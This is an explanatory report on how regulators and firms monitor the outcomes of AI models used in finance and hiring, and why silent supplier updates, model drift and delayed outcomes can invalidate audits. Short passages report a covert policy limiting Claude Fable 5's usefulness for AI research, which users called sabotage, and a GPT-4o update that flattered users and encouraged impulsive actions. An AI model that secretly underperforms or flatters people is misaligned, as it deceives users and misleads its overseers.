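# Can outcome monitoring keep pace with rapidly changing AI behavior?

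## What outcome monitoring is and how often it happens

Outcome monitoring means checking how an AI system's decisions affect people, such as whether borrowers can afford the loans a lending model approves, whether an insurer's claims tool pays valid claims, or whether a hiring tool passes over qualified women. It is different from checking how the system works internally or whether the firm running it has completed the required paperwork. Firms do most outcome monitoring themselves. Their findings are then reviewed, usually for a group of firms at a time, by a supervisor (or regulator), a public authority that oversees firms under existing rules.

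Supervisors check outcomes at intervals, and AI systems can change in between. If a bank answers customers through an outside supplier's language model, the supplier may replace the model without changing the product name. If that happens in June, a review from March is weak evidence about the new model. The review interval is the time from one check to the next. The exposure window is the time from a harmful change in the system until somebody stops the harm. If only the periodic review catches the problem, the exposure window can last as long as the review interval, plus the time it takes for the harm to show and for the authorities to act.

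Regulators can instead write rules about design. A design rule for lending might list the data a credit model may use, require a statistician to validate the model before launch, and forbid methods that nobody can explain. An inspector can check all of this before the first customer applies. But the rule has to describe the technology, and a lender can follow it and still lend to people who cannot repay. An outcome rule lets the firm choose its method but holds it responsible for the result, so the same rule covers a human loan officer, a simple scorecard and an AI agent. However, nobody can observe a result until it has already affected a customer.

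### The Consumer Duty and its yearly cycle

The UK's Consumer Duty is an outcome rule of this kind. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, brought it into force on 31 July 2023 and extended it a year later to closed products, which firms no longer sell but customers still hold. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers in four areas: products and services that meet customers' needs, fair value for the price, communications that customers understand, and adequate support. They owe customers the same outcomes whether a person or a model makes the decision, and they stay responsible when a third party delivers part of the service.

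Firms must also monitor whether customers get those outcomes. *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), a set of findings the FCA published on 27 July, says a firm should be able to explain what it learns from its information, how it uses the information to spot risks, what it does in response, and how it knows whether the response worked. Firms mostly use ordinary information, such as complaints, customer feedback, the rate at which customers leave, missed service standards, and checks on sample files. Better firms define a good outcome for each product and each stage of the customer's journey, then compare groups of customers, including those made vulnerable by illness, bereavement or money trouble.

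The FCA's *Consumer Duty board reports*, a review of the first annual reports from 180 firms, restates what the regulator requires. At least once a year, each firm must prepare a report for its governing body with the results of its monitoring and any action needed in response, and the governing body must review the report, challenge it and agree what the firm will do. Some boards in the 2026 findings received outcome data throughout the year, and one small firm reviewed its unresolved customer queries every week.

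The FCA's own reviews don't follow a fixed schedule. It picks a theme, gathers reports and survey answers from a group of firms, and publishes examples of good and poor practice for other firms to learn from. It published its findings on the first board reports in December 2024. It published observations on the second year's reports on 16 April 2026, in time for the third cycle, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes observations in relation to Consumer Duty board reports* (2026). CMS's *FCA Review* covers another review, published on 10 July 2026, for which the FCA surveyed 38 firms about the design of products and services. The FCA published its outcomes-monitoring findings 17 days later, drawing on a survey of 56 firms.

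The formal route can be slow. If a lender's AI began to mislead customers in August 2024, just after the first reporting year closed, the board's next annual report would have been due by the end of July 2025. The FCA published its observations on that round of reports in April 2026, about twenty months after the change. This is close to the worst case. An alert firm would see complaints rise within weeks, and the FCA also hears from whistleblowers, consumers and other agencies between reports, but these faster routes all depend on somebody noticing the problem.

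The FCA's July 2026 findings are mixed. Some firms relied on lagging indicators, which change only after the harm has happened, and had no clear thresholds or forward-looking measures. Some treated operational activity, such as the share of enquiries that turn into sales, as a measure of how customers fared. Many boards reviewed and approved reports without visibly challenging them. The FCA also found good work. One firm examined the applicants it had rejected, learned that certain sales channels were sending it people without enough income or savings for a high-risk product, and dropped two paid affiliates.

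AI appears in the FCA's findings mainly as a tool that helps firms monitor or serve customers. One firm added an in-app chat in which AI routed queries and looked for keywords that might indicate vulnerability. Over six months, its average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and its average resolution time fell from four days to under three hours. The FCA counts this as good practice, and faster replies surely help customers with urgent questions. But the figures don't show how many vulnerable customers the keyword search missed, or whether that number would change if the software changed. None of the FCA's examples describes a firm rechecking its outcomes because a supplier had changed an AI model.

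### Review cycles elsewhere

Other regimes use different intervals. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two, the auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Because an audit's validity depends on its date, an employer can rely on a ten-month-old audit even if the vendor retrained the tool last week.

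The European Union's AI Act regulates both the design of AI systems and their monitoring after sale. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as one used for hiring or consumer credit scoring, a provider must meet design requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. After the sale, the provider must carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analyzing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime under a plan the provider writes. The Act sets no interval for this monitoring, but providers must generally report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, and sooner for the gravest. These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed deferring them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2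 August 2028 at the latest for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

| Check | Who carries it out | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty monitoring | The firm | Regularly, at intervals the firm chooses |
| Consumer Duty board report | The firm's governing body | At least once a year |
| FCA reviews of groups of firms | The FCA | No fixed interval |
| Local Law 144 bias audit | An independent auditor | Within the year before the tool's use |
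| EU post-market monitoring | The provider of the AI system | Throughout the system's life, on the provider's own plan |
| EU serious-incident report | The provider, to a national authority | Generally within 15 days of learning of the incident |

Most of these rows describe checks made on a fixed schedule or at times set in the firm's own plan. Only the last describes a check triggered by an event, which is harm that the provider already knows about.

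### The Mills Review's diagnosis

The fullest official account of why this may fall short is Mills (2026), *AI and the future of retail financial services*. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could transform retail finance by 2030 and beyond, and he published the results in July 2026, drawing on 140 written submissions. He argues that supervisors designed their methods for risks that sit within a single firm and that a periodic review can find. Those methods are poorly suited to AI models that many firms share. When a widely used model's behavior changes, because of an update or because its input data no longer resemble its training data, each firm may see "only marginal signals, insufficient to prompt action." The pattern is visible only across firms, and the harm may be widespread by the time anyone notices it.

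Suppose fifty insurers use the same claims model. Each handles 2,000 claims a month and wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 40. An update raises the error rate to 2.4%, so each insurer now wrongly refuses 48. Chance alone moves an insurer's monthly count by about six in either direction (one standard deviation), and a rise of eight or more would occur roughly one month in ten even if the model hadn't changed, so no sensible manager would raise an alarm. Across all fifty insurers, though, the count rises from 2,000 to 2,400, while chance accounts for only about 44, so anyone who could see the pooled figures would know immediately that something had changed.

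The example makes the pooled view look better than it is, since it assumes that every insurer already knows which refusals were wrong and counts them in the same way. Mills describes the danger conditionally, reasoning from shared suppliers and citing no incident. He has better evidence that suppliers are shared, because firms told his review that they depend on a core group of American models and a handful of very large cloud companies. He also notes that more than 20 frontier models, the most capable of their time, came out between the start of his work in late 2025 and its publication. That figure counts releases across the whole industry. The next section discusses the evidence on how often models change for a particular firm.

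Mills also asks where existing rules come under strain as AI acts more independently. He sorts uses of AI into five levels, named after the role left to the human, and rates each regulatory regime at each level. His ratings for the Consumer Duty are these:

| Level and human role | Example of what the AI does | State of the Consumer Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Summarizes product terms | Operates effectively |
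| 2. Collaborator | Compares savings products with the user's input | Operates effectively |
| 3. Consultant | Builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences | Operates effectively, with questions about fair value and suitability |
| 4. Approver | Prepares an application or transfer for sign-off | Increasing complexity: consent, understanding and fair value become harder to show |
| 5. Observer | Carries out actions within agreed limits and logs them | Pressure point: outcomes themselves may be difficult to evidence |

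Level 5 poses a fundamental problem for outcome monitoring. An agent that manages somebody's savings may make thousands of small decisions over a year, none of which the customer approves individually. Mills warns that consumers may suffer a loss before they are aware of it. People do not complain about losses they have not noticed, yet complaints are among the most common indicators in the FCA's findings.

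The Duty can be at risk even when humans make the decisions. The strain Mills measures in this table comes from autonomy, but the faint-signal problem comes from many firms depending on one supplier, which can happen at any level. For example, after an update, a model that only summarizes loan terms can start leaving out early-repayment charges at every firm that uses it, even if a human adviser reads every summary. In the same exercise, Mills rates the rules on operational resilience, which deal with firms' ability to withstand disruption, as facing "increasing complexity" from level 1 because firms share providers.

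In his third recommendation, the one most relevant to monitoring, Mills asks the FCA to track how far firms move along the five levels, clarify how existing rules apply as they do, and expect stronger evidence from firms. He says firms should monitor how their systems behave in use, keep testing them after launch, maintain controls that detect when a system leaves its expected bounds, and have managers who respond when that happens. Financial models are traditionally approved through validation at a single point in time, which he argues is not always enough for general-purpose AI, because its behavior can drift or surprise. Mills thinks the FCA can do all this within its present framework. He does not specify how often a firm should test or how large a change in behavior should count as out of bounds.

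His sixth recommendation is to address the faint signal with AI tools for supervisors and more continuous data from firms. The FCA's board and executive will decide whether to adopt each of his seven recommendations.

The FCA has since begun to set out its expectations. In June 2026 it invited firms to contribute examples for a guide to good and poor practice in AI, which it said would cover topics such as how firms test models and monitor outcomes. It published the guide, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October, with examples from supervisory work, industry and its own testing schemes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, identifies three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The guide also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance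 warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). On 24 November the FCA added *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

Lawyers disagree about how much this settles. Rundle (2026) complained in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, an opinion piece for the trade magazine Investment Week, that the October guide does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Others read it as a prelude to tougher treatment, and in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers warn of supervisory and enforcement action over failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 companies.

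### Why the FCA keeps to outcomes

The FCA has declined to write a rulebook for AI. According to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, a law-firm briefing from December 2025, the regulator again told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it would remain technology-neutral and focused on outcomes, and would rely on the Consumer Duty and its other existing rules. One of these, the Senior Managers Regime, makes named executives personally accountable for their part of the business. This lets the FCA hold someone to account even when the model came from a supplier it does not supervise.

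The argument from speed is the best known. According to Braidwood, who writes for a compliance vendor, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, ruled out AI-specific regulation in December 2025 because the technology changes "every three to six months." A regulator needs time to consult on a detailed rule, and firms need time to comply, so a rule about how to validate one generation of models could be out of date before it took effect. It could also do harm by holding firms to a method that no longer suited the models they used. A duty to deliver fair value would still apply after the models changed.

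Mills reaches the same conclusion from responses to his review. Firms and other respondents wanted to know how to apply the existing system and did not want it changed. He adds that certainty about how outcome rules apply to AI would help Britain attract investment. This evidence warrants some caution because regulated firms have an obvious interest in avoiding new rules, and Mills writes that he was proud to help build the approach through the Consumer Duty.

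The main complaint about the policy has been that it is vague. Firms must deliver good outcomes but have no list of steps that would count as enough, so they cannot easily tell whether their monitoring would satisfy a supervisor. LawFuel reports that at the start of 2026 the Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The FCA addresses the vagueness with examples of good practice, which have an advantage over rules because the regulator can replace them without formally changing its rulebook.

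If the technology changes every three to six months, as Rathi's figure suggests, a yearly board report covers two to four versions. The duty to treat customers well applies to every version, but evidence about one does not carry over to the next. A board that signs its report in July may be relying on eleven months of results from models the firm no longer uses and a few weeks of results from the one its customers now deal with.

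## How deployed AI systems change after they are reviewed

A firm that uses a supplier's language model usually accesses it through an API, which lets the firm's software send requests and receive answers. Each request specifies a model by name. The supplier can change the model behind that name between two reviews, even if the firm changes nothing and its records show the same name.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways a deployed AI system can change after review. In version drift, the supplier keeps the same model under the same name but delivers it differently, for example with a new safety filter or reconfigured servers. In product drift, the supplier replaces the model behind the name, redirects requests to another model, or retires the original model. Either can make an audit invalid, meaning that its result no longer describes the system in use. Outsiders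 who see only the system's answers often can't tell which kind of drift has occurred.

### What changes and who can see it

A supplier can retrain a model, changing its weights (the numbers it learns in training), without renaming it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in about a year. Some model names are aliases, which the supplier points at whatever version it currently recommends. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, followed one alias, deepseek-chat, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An alias lets customers receive new versions without changing their software, but it also means the model they use can change without any action on their part. A firm that wants to avoid this can ask for a pinned version, which is supposed to stay fixed.

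Pinning keeps the model fixed, but the supplier can still change the rest of the system. This includes the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message; filters that block some questions and answers; routing software that selects the server or model for each request; and default settings, such as how long the model reasons.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in 2026, changed several times in one summer. Goldman reported on 10 June that the company had dropped a policy of covertly limiting the model's use for AI research, after researchers and developers accused it of sabotage (*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Two days later the US government put export controls on the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everybody until 1 July (*Redeploying Fable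 5*, 2026). According to Facchini, the model came back with the same weights and a new safety filter. By 7 August Anthropic had cut its blocks on biology questions by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). A mortgage lender would have no reason to care about the biology filters, but it would care about losing its model for nineteen days, especially if nobody had checked the replacement for the job.

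Faults can change how a system behaves without anyone deciding to change it. Anthropic, for instance, runs the same models on several kinds of hardware, and an error on one kind can degrade answers for only some customers.

Results can also change while the software stays the same. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that the data a system receives may come to differ from the data its developers tested it on, that people adapt to its outputs, and that they find new uses for it. OpenAI noticed in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. A lender might start taking applications through a comparison site and find that most of the applicants its model assesses now have irregular incomes.

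| What changes | Who changes it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, under the same name | The supplier | The supplier, and others if it announces the change |
| The model an alias or old name points to | The supplier or a hosting company | Anyone who reads the changelog, if there is an entry |
| System prompt, filters, routing and defaults | The supplier, or the firm for the parts it controls | Whoever made the change, and sometimes users |
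| Behavior, through a fault in serving | Nobody on purpose | Often users first, as worse answers |
| The customers and their data | Customers, markets and the firm's own sales channels | The firm, if it tracks who uses the system |

Regulators can see less of an AI system than their legal powers suggest. Vadlamani and colleagues list them among the auditors who can typically see documentation, logs or a system's internals, whereas outside researchers can only try inputs and look at outputs. But a bank that rents its model also sees only inputs and outputs, plus whatever the supplier chooses to share. A regulator that asks the bank for its records will therefore learn little about the model. To learn more, it would have to ask the supplier, which it might not supervise.

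### Changes that suppliers reversed

Researchers have documented changes in deployed AI systems for several years. Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and, as Facchini recounts, found large differences between the two months in how each model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI hadn't disclosed when or how it updated the models. Since then, suppliers have published accounts of their own changes that went wrong.

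On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had expected a subtle change and didn't announce it in advance. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem clearly from usage data and feedback. It changed the system prompt that night and started restoring the old version on Monday.

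One likely contributor was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Anyone who relies on customer feedback to monitor outcomes should be worried, because people liked the update in trials and their approval helped get a harmful change released.

Faults degraded some answers from Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), describes one bug that affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and a separate one that affected Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. According to the log, the first bug affected "a small percentage" of requests. However, InfoQ (2025), reporting on the company's later technical account, gives a figure of 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. That account covers three overlapping faults: a routing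 error, misconfigured servers that corrupted output, and a compiler bug. Each produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports didn't point to a single cause.

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut waiting times. It had also tried to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model worked without a record of why it had taken earlier actions. Finally, Anthropic had instructed the model in the system prompt to give shorter answers.

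Anthropic's internal tests didn't reproduce the complaints at first. When engineers ran a broader set, one test showed a 3% drop from the added line. The changes didn't affect the API, so a bank whose customer chatbot used the API could truthfully have reported that the chatbot was unchanged, even while its programmers struggled with the same model in Claude Code.

| Change | Began | Reversed or fixed | Company's dated account |
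|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April (5 days) | 2 May (8 days) |
| Sonnet 4 fault | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (30 days) | 9 September (35 days) |
| Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 fault | 26 August 2025 | 5 September (10 days) | 9 September (14 days) |
| Claude Code reasoning default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April (34 days) | Notice in the product at rollout |
| Claude Code memory bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April (15 days) | 23 April (28 days) |
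| Claude Code prompt line | 16 April 2026 | 20 April (4 days) | 23 April (7 days) |

The last column slightly overstates how long the companies were silent. OpenAI had shared some details earlier in the same week, and Anthropic had opened an investigation on its public status page the week before its September account.

All six changes began and ended within five weeks. A yearly or even quarterly review could miss all of them, because the old behavior might be back before anyone sampled a file. The table probably also makes suppliers look quicker to respond than they are, since it contains only changes that somebody caught. Anthropic says users made the Claude Code fixes possible by sending in specific, reproducible examples. Programmers notice quickly when a tool stops working, but borrowers are much less likely to spot a charge missing from a loan summary.

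### A bias audit repeated after a year

Facchini tested what happens to a formal audit result when the model keeps changing by asking language models to act as venture capitalists. Each model read a short startup pitch with the founder's name and university, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same, while the founders varied across 36 names, chosen to signal gender and six different origins, and six universities. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were not (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). A model judged each of the 216 resulting founders 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

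The first wave, on 14 September 2025, covered four models. Facchini repeated the audit exactly a year later with six models, then tested six models on six different pitches on 18 and 19 October 2026. The three waves totaled 248,400 calls over 13 months. The prompts in the first two waves were identical byte for byte, so their wording can't explain any difference between those waves' results.

Only one of the four original models was still available under its old name after a year. On 14 May 2026, Together AI withdrew DeepSeek's model from the service Facchini had used. Mistral retired its model on 31 May, and Google shut its model down the next day. OpenAI still served GPT-4.1 under a dated name meant to identify one fixed version, but in October it announced that it would retire this model too, in January 2027.

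GPT-4.1 favored founders from elite universities in both 2025 and 2026, but by less in 2026. Facchini measures this premium with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the spread of the individual amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, or from about €17,000 per founder to €13,000. A premium for French names, 0.30 in 2025, disappeared. Five weeks after the 2026 measurement, the elite premium was 0.38, so the change over the year looks larger than ordinary variation.

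A joint test of all nine effects that Facchini measured gives a *p*-value of 0.005, meaning that such a large difference in the overall pattern would be rare if nothing had changed. But no single effect's change was statistically significant once Facchini accounted for testing nine effects at once and for the fact that calls about the same name aren't independent of one another. It's reasonable to conclude that the model's pattern of bias changed, but less certain that the elite premium in particular shrank.

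The premium for elite founders appeared in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five suppliers, and in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in the last wave. Its size and form were much less stable. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders at a rate 7 percentage points higher than others, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more than the other founders it funded. With its successor, the difference in money fell to about €9,400, but the difference in funding rates rose to 33 points. An auditor who kept measuring only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

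The same figures look alarming as impact ratios, the measure that New York's hiring law uses. They imply that the old model funded non-elite founders at 0.89 times the elite rate, and the new one at 0.63 times. The law doesn't cover venture capital or education. But a common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of possible discrimination, and a similar shift between men and women would take a hiring tool's ratio from above that threshold to well below it.

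For Mistral's models, the direction of change depends on the measure. Cohen's *d* rose from 0.23 for the old model to 0.51 for the new one, while the gap in euros fell from about €24,000 to €20,000. The new model's amounts varied less, so a smaller gap produced a larger *d*.

Some of the limitations are serious. Facchini compared three of the four successors with models tested a year earlier, so the effects of time can't be separated from those of changing the model. In 2025 the software didn't record which model had answered. Facchini also ran each model only twice within the five weeks of autumn 2026, which makes it hard to interpret the rise in Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium from 0.71 to 0.88 under an unchanged name. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether something changed or the model simply varies that much. Behavior can also stay stable between versions. Facchini cites an earlier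 comparison in which GPT-3.5's answers on 18 biases in managers' decisions stayed largely consistent between an early and a late version.

Facchini explains the results with a theory of "evidence anchoring." Under this theory, models trained on similar data share a bias, so the bias persists when a supplier swaps one model for another, but the audit describes only one model and stops applying when that model is replaced. Facchini says the theory came after the first two waves, so its fit with their data is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Facchini fixed the direction of only one main hypothesis in advance, that the premium would hold across different pitches.

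The theory suggests auditing whole classes of models, since findings about a class should last longer. But the findings that last might not be the ones a supervisor needs. A class-wide audit in 2025 could have established that these models favor elite founders. To correct that bias, a firm would have to know how large it is and whether it affects the decision or the amount, and those findings went out of date.

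### What suppliers promise and disclose

Facchini also reviewed the public documents of five suppliers and one hosting company to see how much notice customers get before a model is retired. For generally available models, OpenAI and Mistral promise six months, Anthropic 60 days, and Together AI two to three weeks. Google promises no notice for its stable models, though it gave three and a half months for the one in the study. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months for theirs, half of what their policies state. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company didn't give a reason.

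Suppliers make these promises in documentation that they can edit, and none of the published contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same. A large bank may have negotiated better terms in private, which a study of public documents can't rule out. Notice periods mainly cover when models will be retired. OpenAI warns that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output, but it doesn't commit to dates.

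Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it materially affects what users experience and the supplier hasn't publicly disclosed it. By this definition, the Claude Code memory bug was silent until Anthropic explained it, but the lower reasoning default was not, because users saw a notice. They also scored the public records of nine suppliers on 29 questions, such as whether customers can pin an exact version and whether the changelog covers changes in behavior. The suppliers averaged 44.4% of the available points. Meta scored lowest at 21.6%, and Cohere and OpenAI scored highest at about 62% each.

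Seven of the nine suppliers published numerical safety results, and eight kept a changelog, though only two flagged safety-relevant changes in it. But an outsider could not verify for any of the nine that the model served through the API was the one in the published evaluation. For example, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 describes models called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while its API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't connect them. Anthropic came closest by naming the exact version it had evaluated, but customers still have to trust that the API uses the same weights, prompt and filters.

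Some of this is fixable. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files that changes if the files do. An auditor who records the hash can check later whether the same files are in use. Outsiders could also test the models, but six of the nine suppliers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it. Cohere, which has the highest percentage on the scorecard, explicitly bans it.

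A single rater assigned the scores, although a co-author checked the evidence behind them. The scores measure public disclosure, so a supplier with a low score may still keep excellent private records. Abraham and Bucknall want rules on which changes must trigger disclosure or a new evaluation. Such rules would matter most where suppliers keep private records that outsiders cannot request.

They also found that the same model name can refer to different services at different sellers. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own API lacks. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. These differences make it harder to spot a faulty update by pooling results across firms. Fifty insurers may all report using the same model, but if they buy it through different hosts, a change can reach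 them months apart or reach only some of them.

### How often one firm's model changes

The release dates in Facchini's study give a better sense of what one customer faces than the industry-wide count in the Mills Review. Between 9 July and 2 September 2026, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic released five models that the study later tested. Two were versions of Google's Gemini Flash, released 20 days apart. On 8 October, eight weeks after releasing the older version, gemini-3.7-flash, Google began sending requests for it to its successor.

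Pinned models last longer than those behind an alias. DeepSeek's original model was available on Together AI's service for at most nine months after its release, and GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months when OpenAI shuts it down. A firm that pins its model might therefore go a full year between Consumer Duty board reports without replacing it. A firm using the deepseek-chat alias would have received a new release about every two months, or roughly six between board reports. Neither firm could use the public record to count changes to filters, prompts and servers.

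## The delay between a change and its visible outcomes

If a firm changes its model every two months and the model's decisions take three months to turn out well or badly, the results the firm studies today usually come from a model it no longer uses. Reviewing those results more often helps only up to a point.

### Adding up the delays

The exposure window has five parts. If a lender's model starts approving loans that people can't afford, nobody can see the mistake until borrowers miss payments. This wait is the outcome lag. Data on the missed payments then takes time to get from the loan system into a report, which is the reporting delay. The third part is the wait for the next review. Someone then has to analyze the figures to find out whether the rise in missed payments is real and what caused it. Finally, the lender or the regulator has to respond. In the slow Consumer Duty case described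 earlier, the wait for the board report alone took nearly a year.

If reviews happen every T days and a change is equally likely to come on any day, the average wait for the next review is T/2. The average wait is longer when reviews are equally frequent but irregular, like the FCA's, because a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. For example, reviews that alternate between gaps of three and 21 months come once a year on average, but the average wait is more than nine months instead of six.

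A fault may also end before anybody looks, because a spot check covers only how the system behaves that day. If checks are T days apart, they miss a fault lasting D days with probability 1 − D/T, when D is less than T. Quarterly checks would miss a 30-day fault, like the one in Claude Sonnet 4, about two times in three. Monthly checks would miss a five-day fault, like the GPT-4o update, five times in six. A reviewer who samples records from the whole period can still find a fault that has ended, which may help customers get compensation but comes too late to prevent the harm.

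If a fault causes 200 extra bad decisions a day, each takes 90 days to show, and reviews happen every T days, the fault will cause an average of 200 × (90 + T/2) bad decisions before a review can reveal it. This excludes the time needed for reporting, analysis and response.

| Review interval | Average wait for review | Bad decisions if outcomes take 90 days | Bad decisions if outcomes show at once |
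|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 182.5 days | 54,500 | 36,500 |
| Monthly (30 days) | 15 days | 21,000 | 3,000 |
| Daily | Half a day | 18,100 | 100 |

Faster review helps little once outcome lag is the largest part of the exposure window. Moving from yearly to monthly reviews prevents 33,500 bad decisions. Moving from monthly to daily takes thirty times as many reviews and prevents only 2,900 more, because the system makes 18,000 bad decisions before the first outcome is visible. A firm that kept monthly reviews but saw outcomes in 45 days would reduce the total to 12,000, far fewer than with daily reviews and the old lag.

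All these figures are optimistic because they assume that reviewers catch the fault in the first review that includes any bad outcomes, but reviewers usually need enough cases to rule out chance.

Mills expects supervision to move from "episodic, often retrospective" intervention towards near-real-time monitoring. The last column of the table shows how much this could achieve for harms that are visible immediately, such as a chatbot that stops answering. For unaffordable loans, a real-time feed of defaults would mostly reflect decisions made months earlier.

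### How long outcomes take

Card fraud has one of the shorter lags. According to Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, customers report unrecognized charges within days or weeks, though payment firms commonly wait 120 days or more before judging a fraud model. Solozobov puts the lag for insurance claims at months to years, and notes that the outcomes of some clinical predictions may not appear for years.

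In lending, part of the delay comes from the definition of default. Under international banking rules, a loan generally counts as in default once a payment is 90 days overdue. A borrower whose first payment is due after a month and who never pays therefore defaults about four months after taking out the loan, while one who pays for a year and then stops defaults after about fifteen months.

Checks at regulated firms add to the delay. Solozobov estimates that a firm can take six months or longer to confirm a possible problem after spotting it, because outcomes arrive late and quality checks and manual validation take more time. *On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts* describes a financial firm whose models became less accurate over time, but whose security policies ruled out feeding them live data without manual checks.

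Some outcomes never arrive. A lender that rejects an applicant won't learn whether that person would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates this problem from ordinary delay. A firm's accuracy figures are out of date but otherwise sound if the arrival of an outcome doesn't depend on the model's decision or on what the outcome is. But if the model's decisions determine which outcomes can be observed, the figures are biased, and waiting longer doesn't fix them. For example, a lender's default rate might fall after an updated model wrongly refuses thousands of reliable borrowers.

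*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how delayed outcomes affect an automatic alarm. The alarm was set to go off when a classifier's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, fell more than 5% below its starting level. With instant outcomes, it went off soon after the classifier began to deteriorate. With a one-week delay, it went off several steps later, and with a delay of a month or a year, it never went off during the 20-step simulation. The one-month result depends heavily on the simulation's length, because the delay took up 18 of the 20 steps. The one-year delay, which the paper describes as the most realistic for mental-health outcomes, was equivalent to 219 steps.

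### Three kinds of drift

Anyone who can't wait for outcomes has to work with what is available on the day, which is the data going into the model and the scores coming out. Whether that is enough depends on what has changed. Statisticians write the data going in as *x*, the eventual outcome as *y*, and distinguish three kinds of drift:

- Input drift, or covariate shift, is a change in *p(x)*, the mix of cases. A lender starts to receive more applications from self-employed people.
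- Base-rate drift, or prior probability shift, is a change in *p(y)*, how common an outcome is. Defaults rise from 5% of loans to 10%.
- Concept drift is a change in *p(y|x)*, the link between inputs and outcomes. People with the same income, job and debts as last year's borrowers now default more often, perhaps because interest rates have gone up.

All three can occur together, and all describe changes in the world around a model that stays the same. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model is fixed and the system around it works properly, any lasting change in its performance must come from the data. A firm that rents its model can't rely on this reasoning, because an unannounced update can change the model's decisions even when the applicants and their repayment habits stay the same.

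A lender can detect input drift by comparing this month's applications with last year's, but this comparison doesn't reveal concept drift. Suppose the lender receives identical applications in two different months and its model gives them identical scores, but 5% of the first month's borrowers will default and 10% of the second month's will. Any statistic the lender calculates from the applications and scores will be the same for both months, so it can't use those statistics to detect the difference in default rates.

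Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this. If outcomes are known for old inputs but not for new ones, one can determine a model's accuracy on the new inputs only by assuming enough about the shift to leave just one possible relationship between inputs and outcomes. No single method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift.

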